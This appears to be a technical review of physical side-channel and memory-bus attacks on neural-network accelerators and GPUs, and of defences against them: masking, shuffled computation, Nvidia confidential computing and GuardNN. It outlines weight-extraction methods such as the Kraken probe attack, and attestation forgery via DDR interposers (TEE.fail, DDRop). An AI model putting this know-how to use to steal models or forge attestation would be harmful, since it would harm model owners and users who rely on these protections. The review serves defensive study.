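A network's structure is the easiest part to recover from power measurements. Different kinds of layer draw power in different patterns, and layers with more neurons take longer. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that recovered complete architectures, though only from a limited list of common ones. The attacks assume, for example, that every grid of weights is square. On a commercial Xilinx accelerator, Horváth and colleagues found that a 1-by-4 grid and a 2-by-2 grid produced very similar recordings, differing only slightly in timing. An attacker who considers only square grids would misidentify the 1-by-4 grid.

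Exact weights are much harder to recover. All the weight attacks in that review require the attacker to know the network's structure and its exact inputs, and most recovered just one 3-by-3 grid of weights. Attackers did best on binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, recovering between 99.99% and 100% of the weights.

With longer weights, small errors accumulate from layer to layer, because the attacker needs each layer's outputs to predict what happens in the next. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated these errors by adding random noise to the weights of several image classifiers. MobileNet kept an accuracy of about 78% only if the correlation between the true and the stolen weights was above 0.9994. They put the best extraction so far at 99.75%, which wouldn't be enough. However, the simulated thief didn't retrain the noisy copy. Retraining it, as in the tests of selective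 encryption, would probably improve the result.

Attacks have worked best on simple hardware. Yoshida and colleagues recovered the weights from an array of nine arithmetic units, as cited in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026). Gongye and colleagues attacked a highly parallel accelerator but could recover only grids with one input channel and one output channel.

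Won and colleagues (2021) partly succeeded in attacking a commercial accelerator without knowing how the chip worked inside, which made their test more realistic. Lee and colleagues regard the attack as a real threat that a more complex analysis could extend.

An attacker who wants the user's input usually has only one recording of it, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. Identifying only the input's category takes less information. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues recorded the Xilinx chip's radiation while it classified handwritten digits, and trained a second network on labelled recordings. The second network identified 88.60% of new digits correctly, and the attack required no knowledge of the network on the chip. Telling ten digits apart is an easy test, but when a medical device classifies its input, the category can be the patient's diagnosis.

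### Splitting a value into shares

Masking splits every value $x$ into random shares. With two shares modulo $K$,

$$x_1 + x_2 \equiv x \pmod K$$

The chip picks $x_1$ at random for each run and computes $x_2$ to match. Each share on its own is just a random number.

In the following example $K$ is 256, so an 8-bit circuit only has to drop the final carry. Numbers from 128 to 255 stand for negative numbers, so 221 means −35. The network multiplies two inputs by the weights 3 and −7 and adds the products.

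| Step | Real value | Share 1 | Share 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 20 | 200 | 76 |
| Times 3 | 60 | 88 | 228 |
| Second input | 5 | 130 | 131 |
| Times −7 | −35 | 114 | 107 |
| Sum of the products | 25 | 202 | 79 |

The chip computes each column separately, and the final shares still add up to 25 modulo 256. An attacker may know that the first input was 20 but not that its first share was 200, so the predictions in correlation power analysis no longer work.

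The ReLU function breaks this separation because its output depends on the sign of its input. It keeps 25 but replaces −35 with zero. The shares of −35 in the table, 114 and 107, both look positive, but another random choice could give 250 and 227, which both look negative. The sign depends on the carries from all the lower bits of the sum. The chip could find the sign by adding the shares, but that would put the secret value on its wires.

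XOR shares make the sign easy to find. The number 25 is 00011001, which the chip can split into 10110010 and 10101011. XORing the two top bits gives 0, so the number is positive, and the lower bits don't matter. Addition is now the hard part, because each carry requires an AND of two secret bits. With $a = a_1 \oplus a_2$ and $b = b_1 \oplus b_2$,

$$ab = a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1 \oplus a_2b_2$$

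The middle terms mix the shares. XORing just the first two terms gives $a_1b$, which depends on the secret $b$, so the circuit has to XOR in a fresh random bit first. This order must also hold physically, because if signals reach a gate at slightly different times, its output can briefly carry an unprotected combination. Dubey and colleagues put registers between the gates so that the signals arrive together.

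### MaskedNet and binary networks

*MaskedNet* (2019), by Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, presented the first masked accelerator for neural networks. The accelerator runs binary networks, which need no multipliers. Applying a binary weight to a random share also leaves the share random, which may not be true of other weights. In the example above, a weight of 64 would turn every share into 0, 64, 128 or 192. Those numbers have few ones in binary, so the average power over many runs would reveal the weight.

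MaskedNet splits each input $x$ into two arithmetic shares and sends them to two separate adder trees. According to Lee and colleagues, this leaks the sign bit because the network uses ordinary addition rather than addition modulo $K$. If one share is a random number $r$ from 0 to 255 and the other is $x - r$, the second share is negative in 92% of runs for a dark pixel with the value 20, but in 2% for a bright pixel with the value 250.

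MaskedNet handles the sign bit with circuits designed to use the same power whatever the bit is. It also converts the sums to XOR shares for the activation function, which adds work in every layer. Balancing the power is difficult because it depends on the exact layout of the wires. Dubey and colleagues cite a carefully balanced circuit that still leaked information to a local electromagnetic probe.

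Their next design avoids both the conversion and the balancing by using XOR shares throughout. They built it on a reconfigurable chip for a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,010 neurons each. A single adder does all the additions one after another. The first masked adder took 100 cycles. Replacing it with one that took 31 reduced the product of area and running time from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unprotected chip.

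In tests over millions of power recordings, Dubey and colleagues found no leak traceable to a single share. They also tried an adder built from small masked lookup tables, which halved the product of circuit area and running time but leaked after 270,000 measurements. An attacker could collect that many in seven and a half hours at ten inferences per second.

Splitting a secret bit into two shares doesn't stop an attacker who analyses both shares together. The XOR shares match if the bit is 0 and differ if it is 1. A chip that handles both shares at once therefore processes either zero or two ones when the bit is 0, and always one when it is 1. The average is the same, but the number of ones varies from run to run only when the bit is 0. Detecting this difference in variation takes more measurements than detecting a difference in the average, so masking delays the attack but doesn't prevent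 it.

### Networks that compute modulo K

The designer can make the network compute modulo $K$ instead of correcting the sign leak with special circuits. The shares then add up exactly as masking requires. ModuloNet (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) and a later design by Dubey and Aysu take this approach.

The network's results must still make sense when sums wrap around at $K$. If $K$ is 256, for example, a sum of 300 becomes 44. A larger $K$ avoids this but makes every adder wider, while a smaller one requires training that accounts for the wrap-around. Lee and colleagues note that these designs need a carefully chosen $K$ and significant changes to the network. Computing ReLU also still requires the sign of its input.

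In 2024, Brosch, Probst and colleagues extended arithmetic masking to fixed-point numbers with several bits. The extension makes masking useful for many more networks, since few owners are willing to reduce every weight to +1 or −1.

### A chip with only powers of two

Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) kept XOR shares and restricted the weights to powers of two. They split each value into three shares, using a method called threshold implementation. Each part of a masked circuit gets at most two shares, so even badly timed signals can't combine all three.

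Masking an ordinary multiplier requires many more operations. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 AND operations before any additions. With three shares for each number, every AND becomes nine, or 576 in total. Lee and colleagues report that generic masking of the multipliers and adders would increase the accelerator's energy use 37.9 times.

Multiplying by a power of two only moves the bits to the left. To multiply 5 by 8, the chip moves 00000101 three places and gets 00101000, which is 40. It can do the same to each share:

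| | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 | XOR of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10110010 | 01101100 | 11011011 | 00000101 (5) |
| Moved three places | 10010000 | 01100000 | 11011000 | 00101000 (40) |

The multiplication needs no masked ANDs or random bits because the shares don't interact, but the additions need both. Maji, Banerjee and colleagues designed the adder to avoid combining shares that are no longer independent, and to use fresh random bits where it must combine them. A small masked cipher on the chip supplies these bits.

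The finished chip uses 5.5 times as much energy as an unprotected one and has 64% more area. The effect on a device's total power consumption depends on the accelerator's share of it. In a heart monitor whose accelerator accounts for a tenth of the power, total consumption would rise to 1.45 times its original level, compared with 4.7 times with generic masking.

Restricting weights to powers of two had a negligible effect on accuracy in two medical tasks, detecting irregular heartbeats from an electrocardiogram and recognising epileptic seizures. Both use short signals and small networks. The loss could be larger for a harder task, because powers of two are far apart. A weight of 96 has to become 64 or 128, an error of a third, whereas rounding to an 8-bit whole number changes a weight by at most 0.5. Two of the chip's designers also co-wrote Lee and colleagues' survey, which reports these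 results.

When each weight can take fewer values, an attacker also has fewer candidates to test, so if the masking fails, a weight is easier to identify than an ordinary 8-bit one.

### Shuffled computation

An accelerator can also leave its numbers unmasked and randomise when and where it processes them. This works well for neural networks because the order of the multiplications doesn't affect a sum of whole numbers. In a design by Fang and colleagues (2023), a random sequence determines the order of the multiplications and which arithmetic unit does each one. Varying the unit is meant to counter attackers whose probes can pick out individual units. The chip also estimates its own power use and is designed to keep the total constant.

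Suppose an attacker targets one of the nine products in a 3-by-3 grid. With shuffling, the product appears at any one moment in only one run out of nine. The correlation is then nine times weaker, and the attacker needs about 81 times as many measurements as without shuffling. If the attacker adds up the power over all nine moments, the sum always includes the product, along with the noise from the other eight. The correlation is then only three times weaker, so nine times as many measurements are enough.

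Dubey and colleagues combined shuffling with masking to make it harder to analyse two shares together. Their chip computes the neurons of each layer in the usual sequence but starts at a random one. They estimate that this multiplies the number of measurements an attacker needs by the square of the number of neurons, or by about a million for their network. In their tests, the shuffled chip resisted this kind of attack for at least 3 million measurements. However, there are only 1,010 possible orders, so an attacker who could recognise the starting neuron in each measurement could undo the shuffling.

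Shuffling also adds overhead. Lee and colleagues put several masked and shuffled designs, including the one by Fang and colleagues, at about double the area and power, or more, for the same speed. The power-of-two chip also uses shuffling to protect the user's input in a processing step before the masked multiplications.

### Larger models

Most of these designs run small networks on reconfigurable chips. Three things make them hard to scale up.

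Each masked AND with two shares needs a fresh random bit. A 32-bit adder needs roughly one AND per bit, so an accelerator with 1,000 such adders at 1 GHz would use 4 TB of random data per second. Producing that much would take 250 pipelined AES engines. Designers can reuse random bits or arrange the circuit to need fewer, but Lee and colleagues want more research into how these methods affect security.

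To add two floating-point numbers, a chip compares their exponents, shifts one number by the difference and adjusts the result. With masked numbers, the comparison and the size of the shift must also stay secret. None of the designs above handles this. A language model also needs exponentials and divisions in every attention layer, so it would require more conversions between kinds of shares than a simple classifier.

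Floating-point arithmetic does not by itself protect a network's weights. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents an attack on floating-point weights that begins by studying how a device leaks. Shorter formats probably help the attacker, because each weight has fewer possible values. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues make this point about 8-bit floating point, which shortens the search and reduces the accumulation of errors.

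Dubey and colleagues treat the number of neurons and layers as public, so their masking doesn't hide them. Masked layers still take different amounts of time to run, and an accelerator with off-chip memory reveals much of the network's structure through the memory addresses it accesses. Masking also doesn't detect deliberate faults, so a chip would need something like the cipher-based sensor as well.

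### Does parallelism protect large chips?

If masking adds too much overhead for a large accelerator, its owner may hope that thousands of arithmetic units working at once will hide each other's activity. Brosch and colleagues simulated this for units that process the same input with different weights. They removed all other noise, which gives the attacker the best conditions. With more than 16 units, the signal from any one of them almost disappeared in the combined signal.

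A weak signal can still reveal information if the attacker takes enough measurements. If $n$ units behaved independently, the correlation for one unit would fall to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker would need about $n$ times as many measurements. For 65,536 units, a second of recording would become 18 hours. In the design Brosch and colleagues studied, the units share each input, so they aren't independent. Averaging more measurements therefore can't remove all the interference, which makes the attack harder than this estimate suggests.

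Their analysis covers the power consumption of the whole chip. A small electromagnetic probe can pick up signals mainly from one part of it. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used such a probe to extract weights from a GPU's Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in current networks. They attacked an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module with exposed silicon, and used infrared images of the chip to decide where to place the probe.

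Kraken also uses the GPU's parallelism. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group often share the same weights. Earlier attacks predicted the power of a single thread and treated the other 31 as noise, while Kraken predicts the group's total power. It also combines several intermediate results that depend on the same weight, since a convolution applies each weight to many parts of an image. Both steps reduce the number of measurements it needs.

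The target was a network of two convolutional layers, each with 32 grids of 3-by-3 weights, and the attacker knew the inputs. Language models are far larger, with billions of weights, but an attacker may not need them all. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues point out that many owners fine-tune a public model with low-rank adaptation, which trains only two thin matrices for each large one, much like those in LoRO's masks. With a width of 8, the two matrices together hold 0.4% as many numbers as a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

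In a second experiment, they detected radiation from a desktop GPU, the RTX 4090, from 100 cm away through glass while it ran a language model. They examined how the radiation varied with the number of generated tokens and with the weights. They call this part exploratory. Showing that weights affect a distant signal is much easier than recovering a useful number of them, but it means an attacker may not always have to open the machine.

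## Confidential GPUs: protection that does not depend on the workload

The defences described so far save work by using particular features of neural networks, such as their fixed schedule or their tolerance of small errors. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that protects a language model like any other program, and in some tests it slows the model by less than 1%. If general protection can add so little overhead, there seems to be little reason to design protection around neural networks, at least in data centres.

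### Starting a protected GPU

Nvidia's design extends a processor's TEE to the GPU. The user's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The hypervisor, which manages the server's virtual machines, can start and stop a confidential one but can't read its memory.

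Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nvidia's white paper on the design, describe how the GPU joins this virtual machine:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a secret key.
3. The GPU produces an attestation report, a signed record of its firmware and settings.
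4. The user's software checks the report and, if it passes, allows programs to run on the GPU.

The signature relies on a private key that Nvidia builds into each chip during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a remote service can check the GPU's report together with the CPU's. The model's owner can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until both reports pass.

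Each GPU belongs entirely to one virtual machine. In confidential mode, the GPU disables its debugging port and performance counters and gives the server's management controller only basic health information.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the processor encrypts data for the GPU with AES-GCM and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that other software on the server can also read. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it and checks its authentication tag. Results return the same way.

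AES-GCM needs a new number for every message. Both ends of the link get this number by counting messages, and the receiver checks each message using its own count, so a replayed message fails the check. Unlike MGX, this works for any program, because messages arrive in the order they were sent.

Servers often spread a model over several GPUs joined by Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, traffic between GPUs stays unencrypted even in confidential mode. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack at close to unprotected speed.

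### Memory inside the package

Most of the saving comes from leaving the H100's own memory unencrypted. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia considers it safe from common physical tools such as interposers, small boards that an attacker inserts into a memory connection to watch or change the traffic.

The GPU therefore needs no version numbers, tags or integrity tree for its own memory. It also needs no encryption engines for its memory bus, whereas a chip with 3 TB/s of bandwidth would need 125 of them by the earlier calculation.

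It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that data in GPU memory are encrypted. The white paper mentions keys for encrypting "GPU memories", but its detailed description covers only data that enter or leave the GPU.

Measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that Blackwell, at least, stores no ordinary authentication tags. Confidential mode reserves a fixed 700 MB on a B200 with 183 GB of usable memory, but tags for that much memory would take 2.9 GB, even with only one 8-byte tag per 512 bytes. Without tags, the GPU has to rely on error correction to catch bits flipped inside the package, and Rowhammer attacks can sometimes defeat error correction.

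### Language models with the protection on and off

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in the technology, but their results broadly agree with Nvidia's. The last two rows are Nvidia's figures.

| GPUs | Model | Requests at once | Input / output tokens | Throughput lost |
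|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16–64 | Not given | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16–64 | Not given | 1.7–2.8% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1–32 | 1,024 / 256 | At most 0.6% |
| 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
| 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 2.8–3.6% |
| 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14.4% |
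| 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 16 | 32,768 / 2,048 | None measurable |
| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 1,024 / 1,024 | 2.0–7.5% |
| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |

Differences of a percentage point or two mean little here. When Asad and Grunseid repeated the case in the fifth row, single runs gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. The range in the table is more reliable because it comes from two sets of five repeated runs. NVIDIA advertises 98% of unprotected performance, but its average loss was about 5% with the shorter inputs and 3% with the longer ones.

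The slowdown is larger for training. On eight B200s, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit ones. A step for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid summarise the overhead as 10–13%, which leaves out the 8-bit result.

### Submissions, copies and traffic between GPUs

The arithmetic units run at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from communication between the CPU and the GPU, and among GPUs.

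The encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor submits work to the GPU. vLLM, a common serving program, makes about 185 submissions in each step, which generates the next token for every request in a batch. Asad and Grunseid ran vLLM with Qwen3.5-9B and eight requests at once, and each step took 4.51 ms without protection and 6.79 ms with it.

Software can reduce this delay by recording a sequence of operations and submitting it as a single unit, called a CUDA graph. In a test program with 181 submissions per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. Recording works well because a language model repeats nearly the same operations for every token. The protection in Nvidia's hardware does not depend on the workload, but the software that keeps the overhead low takes advantage of this repetition.

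Asad and Grunseid estimate the delay by multiplying the number of submissions by 12 microseconds. This gives 2.2 ms for their own test program, but they measured 3.7 ms. They call 12 microseconds a minimum, and with eight GPUs they measured about 31 microseconds.

A different problem, GPU idle time between steps, cut Qwen3-8B's throughput by over a third. Without protection, the GPU can start the next step while the previous step's tokens are still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode, the standard software waits for that copy to finish. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as without protection. Nemotron did not have this loss because its design makes the software wait between steps even without protection.

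Encrypting NVLink slows communication between GPUs that share a model. The bandwidth for copying data between GPUs fell by 11–18%, and the delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For the operation that adds up results across GPUs, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%, although Asad and Grunseid list it as 10%.

The effect depends on how the owner divides the model across GPUs. With tensor parallelism, every GPU computes part of each layer, and the GPUs then combine their results. This creates the most traffic during prompt processing, when the GPUs handle many tokens at once. A long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens, which is why MiniMax lost 14.4% with 256 output tokens but about 3% with 2,048.

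Asad and Grunseid also tested inputs of 32,000 tokens with 256-token answers. MiniMax, with its attention layers split between pairs of GPUs, lost 14.5%. Qwen3.5-397B, with its attention layers kept whole and its experts spread over eight GPUs, lost 1.9%. The models differ too, so how the layers were divided may not explain the whole gap.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a B200 spends 22 ms computing the next token for each of 64 requests, about as long as Nemotron took. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s without encryption. The GPU waits for each transfer to finish before it computes.

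| What happens in each step | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU returns 256 bytes of new tokens | 22.0 ms | 22.0 ms | Under 0.1% |
| The processor makes 185 submissions | 22.0 ms | 24.2 ms | 10% |
| The processor sends 100 MB of cached keys and values | 23.9 ms | 32.0 ms | 34% |
| The processor sends 1 GB of weights | 41.4 ms | 122 ms | 195% |

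Larger batches reduce the increase in the second row, because the computation takes longer but the number of submissions stays about the same. They don't help in the last two rows if the amount of transferred data grows as fast as the computation. The unprotected GPU could also overlap its 19.4 ms transfer of 1 GB with its 22 ms of computation. The protected GPU could overlap only part of its 100 ms transfer, so its step would still take at least 4.5 times as long as the unprotected GPU's.

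Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid give an encrypted rate of only 3.5 GB/s. At that rate, the 100 MB transfer would more than double the length of the step.

Switching models has a similar effect. Loading 16 GB of weights takes 0.3 seconds without protection and 1.6 seconds with it. This raises the total time by about 6% if the server switches models every 1,000 steps, and by about 50% if it switches every 100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study of this kind of serving, which also found slower model swaps and lower throughput in confidential mode.

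The white paper describes a faster alternative to bounce buffers, in which the processor and GPU encrypt data directly on the link. It needs support from both chips, and Asad and Grunseid say the hardware and drivers they used don't yet provide it.

### What the GPU still exposes

For this overhead, the user gets protection from the server's operating system, its hypervisor and anyone who taps the link between the processor and the GPU. Keeping the memory in the package also hides which addresses the GPU accesses from outside observers. On a single GPU, for example, someone watching the external links can't see which experts a mixture-of-experts model reads.

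When a model's experts are spread across several GPUs, NVLink traffic may reveal part of the choice of experts, because encryption doesn't hide how much data goes to each GPU. The size and timing of transfers to the CPU can also reveal when the GPU generates tokens. When a server handles many requests together, it is harder to tell which tokens belong to which user.

Confidential mode doesn't mask the numbers inside the arithmetic units, so it doesn't protect against power or electromagnetic measurements like those in Kraken. Disabling the performance counters removes one source of information, but an attacker with a probe doesn't need them. The white paper also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which presumably include opening the package and probing its memory.

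The overhead figures are a poor guide to chips that keep their weights in separate DRAM. Phone and car accelerators usually do, and they still need some form of off-chip memory protection. Consumer graphics cards also have separate memory chips, and Nvidia doesn't list them among the Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. It does list the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with its memory outside the package, but doesn't explain how that memory is protected.

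### Attacks on the processor's TEE

A confidential GPU relies on the processor beside it, which handles prompts before they reach the GPU and answers after they leave it. The processor's memory is in ordinary modules on the motherboard, where an attacker can insert an interposer.

Researchers published several such attacks in 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a low-cost attack that takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A dishonest cloud provider, which confidential computing is supposed to protect users from, would have that control.

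*TEE.fail* (2026) works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 and used it to recover an Intel key that signs attestation reports. With that key, they could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine TDX one.

The researchers then presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own. The GPU that signed the report was genuine, but the user's work ran without protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as explaining that Nvidia's design uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. An attacker who can fake the virtual machine therefore doesn't need to break the GPU.

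In *DDRop*, disclosed in September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited a different weakness. They built an interposer that discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if they were new. The parts cost $159, and installing the board takes one brief visit. On Intel TDX, the attack can forge the attestation of a virtual machine that the attacker controls. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

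The original SGX's integrity tree prevented this kind of replay, but Intel later removed the tree to protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing processors.

### The vendors' replies and possible remedies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, AMD plans no mitigation. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

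Nvidia's August 2025 white paper, published before TEE.fail, lists stopping interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data as a goal. Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to protect DDR memory, but neither promises to stop an attacker with an interposer. A customer who reads only Nvidia's goals could therefore expect more protection than the complete server provides.

AMD responded differently to Fabricked, a software-only attack, by issuing firmware updates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious host could use the attack to read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack was within AMD's threat model because AMD treats the host as untrusted.

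Some operators now also check where a server is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list. These checks make it harder to use a compromised machine elsewhere, but the user still has to trust the staff who guard the approved machine.

Knowing the location would also help with a weakness in the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a user's connection to another machine after the user has verified a legitimate server. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

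Better memory protection for the processor would address the cause of TEE.fail and DDRop, but MGX's method doesn't generally suit processors. Alternatively, the accelerator can prove its identity directly to the user and keep any data passing through the processor encrypted, as in GuardNN.

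## GuardNN and the design of a complete protected system

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) requires trust only in the accelerator, so it does not rely on the processor's attestation. The host processor still plans the schedule and sends commands to the accelerator, but it handles the user's data only in encrypted form. GuardNN computes its version numbers, as MGX does.

GuardNN's design relies on accelerators having few commands. Google's first TPU has about a dozen instructions, which a designer can check for leaks far more easily than a whole operating system. The GuardNN prototype has 21,800 lines of code, including 9,000 for the original accelerator, while a processor's trusted execution environment relies on millions of lines.

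### One session

Suppose a clinic wants to run its own image classifier on a rented accelerator.

1. The accelerator returns its public key and a certificate. The matching private key is unique to the chip, and the manufacturer built it in. The clinic checks the certificate.
2. The clinic and the chip agree on a session key, using a key exchange that is safe even if others are listening. The chip erases all earlier keys and data, picks a random key for its memory and sets its counters to zero.
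3. The clinic sends its weights, encrypted with the session key. The chip decrypts them, encrypts them again with the memory key and writes them to DRAM.
4. The clinic sends an image in the same way.
5. The host tells the chip to run the layers, one instruction at a time.
6. The chip reads the result from DRAM, encrypts it with the session key and returns it through the host.
7. If the clinic asked for integrity protection, the chip signs hashes of the weights, the input, the output and the sequence of instructions. The clinic can then check what the chip ran.

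On the prototype's small control processor, the first two steps took 23.1 ms, and loading the weights of VGG, a large image classifier, took 43.3 ms. Importing an image took 0.1 ms, exporting the answer 0.01 ms and signing it 4.8 ms.

Hua and colleagues call this overhead negligible. That is reasonable for VGG, which took about 63 ms per image on the largest 8-bit version of the prototype. But AlexNet took only about 4 ms, so signing every answer would take longer than computing it. Signing each batch of answers once would solve this.

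### A host that sends the wrong commands

None of GuardNN's instructions outputs unencrypted data. A host that runs the layers in the wrong order gets a useless result that it can't read. If the host exports an intermediate result instead of the final one, the chip encrypts it with the session key, which the host doesn't have. If the host starts a new session, the chip erases the clinic's data first.

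The host does supply one input to the encryption, the version number for reading intermediate results. Suppose the chip wrote a layer's output with version number 5.3, and the host supplies 5.2 for the read. The chip then computes the wrong pad, and decryption produces random-looking numbers. The next layer computes more meaningless numbers from these, and the chip encrypts them as usual.

In GuardNN, the chip sets the version number for writes, so the host can't choose it. The chip advances the number after each instruction that writes a layer's output, which prevents a faulty or malicious schedule from forcing reuse of a number by repeating an instruction. In MGX, the compiler and control program manage the version numbers.

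The host also chooses the addresses, so it could direct the chip to write intermediate results over old weights. The version numbers for the two kinds of data must therefore never match. The marker bits in the 2022 version of MGX would prevent such a match.

Because secrecy doesn't depend on correct commands, a user can choose encryption without integrity protection. A processor's TEE can't offer this choice safely, because an attacker could alter a program inside it to output secrets. A clinic would still want integrity protection, because without it an attacker could change a diagnosis unnoticed.

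GuardNN assumes that one user owns both the model and the input. If the clinic used another company's model, a dishonest clinic and host could export the weights as if they were a result, and the clinic could decrypt them. With two owners, the chip would also have to record who owns each region of memory and export only final results.

### The prototype and its cost

| | Prototype | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
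| Accelerator | CHaiDNN on a reconfigurable chip | Modelled on Google's first TPU |
| Protection | Encryption only | Encryption and integrity |
| Networks | Four image classifiers | Nine, including BERT and a speech network |
| Slowdown, inference | 0.2–3.1% | 5% |
| Slowdown, training | Not tested | 7% |
| Added hardware | About 27% more logic cells | 0.3% more area, 1.8% more power |

Hua and colleagues give the simulated slowdowns as 1.05% and 1.07%. These must be multiples of the unprotected time, meaning slowdowns of 5% and 7%, because they describe a figure of 1.05 for VGG as 5%. With SGX-style protection, the same accelerator took 1.25 times as long for inference and 1.29 times as long for training.

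The prototype's slowdown comes mainly from its three encryption engines, which can't always keep up with the memory. A fourth engine would reduce the largest slowdown to 1.9%. A remote user also can't verify which circuit the reconfigurable chip contains, so although the prototype shows that the design works, it isn't a secure product.

The hardware figures differ so much because CHaiDNN is small. The first TPU covers 331 mm², and the 344 compact encryption engines needed to match its memory bandwidth would take up about 1 mm². A current data-centre chip would need many more engines, because the first TPU's memory delivers only 34 GB/s.

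Secure multi-party computation, which works on encrypted data and needs no trusted chip, was about 100 to 1,000 times slower than unprotected computation in the systems that Hua and colleagues cite.

### Several attackers at once

GuardNN treats the network's structure as public and assumes that the manufacturer is trustworthy and that nobody can observe or disturb the inside of the chip. Protecting against attackers who break these assumptions requires additional defences.

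| Attacker | What GuardNN already does | What a designer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the host | Keeps data secret, detects wrong commands | Ownership records if there are two owners |
| Probes the memory bus | Encrypts and authenticates data | Padding to hide the structure |
| Measures power or radiation | Nothing | Masking, shuffled computation |
| Causes glitches inside the chip | Nothing | A fault sensor and checks on the arithmetic |
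| Plants a hardware trojan | Nothing | Inspection of the design and supply chain |

Attackers can also combine methods. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues describe a malicious software package that triggers an interrupt whenever a layer starts (*SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*). The interrupt reveals little on its own, but it lets a second attacker know exactly when each layer starts and removes much of the noise from timing measurements, so a designer who considers the two attacks separately could dismiss both.

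Xuan and colleagues criticise earlier accelerators for addressing each source of overhead separately. Their 2026 design still excludes power and radiation measurements.

### Conflicts that researchers have documented

Skipping zeros saves time and energy but makes the running time depend on the data. *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) used this to attack services that look up private records. The attacker first trains a classifier on the timing of other queries, then sends a query with a patient's identifier. The service adds the patient's record to the network's input, and the attacker measures how long the answer takes.

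For hospital records, the classifier identified the correct one of ten surgical procedures in about 61% of cases on two kinds of Intel hardware and in 70% on an Nvidia A100. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For medical images, with 11 possible organs, its average accuracy was only 25%.

The timing differences were typically 20,000 to 30,000 clock cycles, or 7 to 10 microseconds at 3 GHz. Asher and colleagues consider this enough for an attack over a network. However, delays on the internet vary by much more, so a distant attacker would probably have to repeat each query many times. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended software defences.

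Turning off zero-skipping would double the running time and use up to 25% more energy per operation. Holding every answer until the slowest would have been ready added only 7.24% to the running time on average, probably because even the slowest inputs contained many zeros. This delay hides the total running time from a remote user, but someone who measures the chip's power can still see when the work ends.

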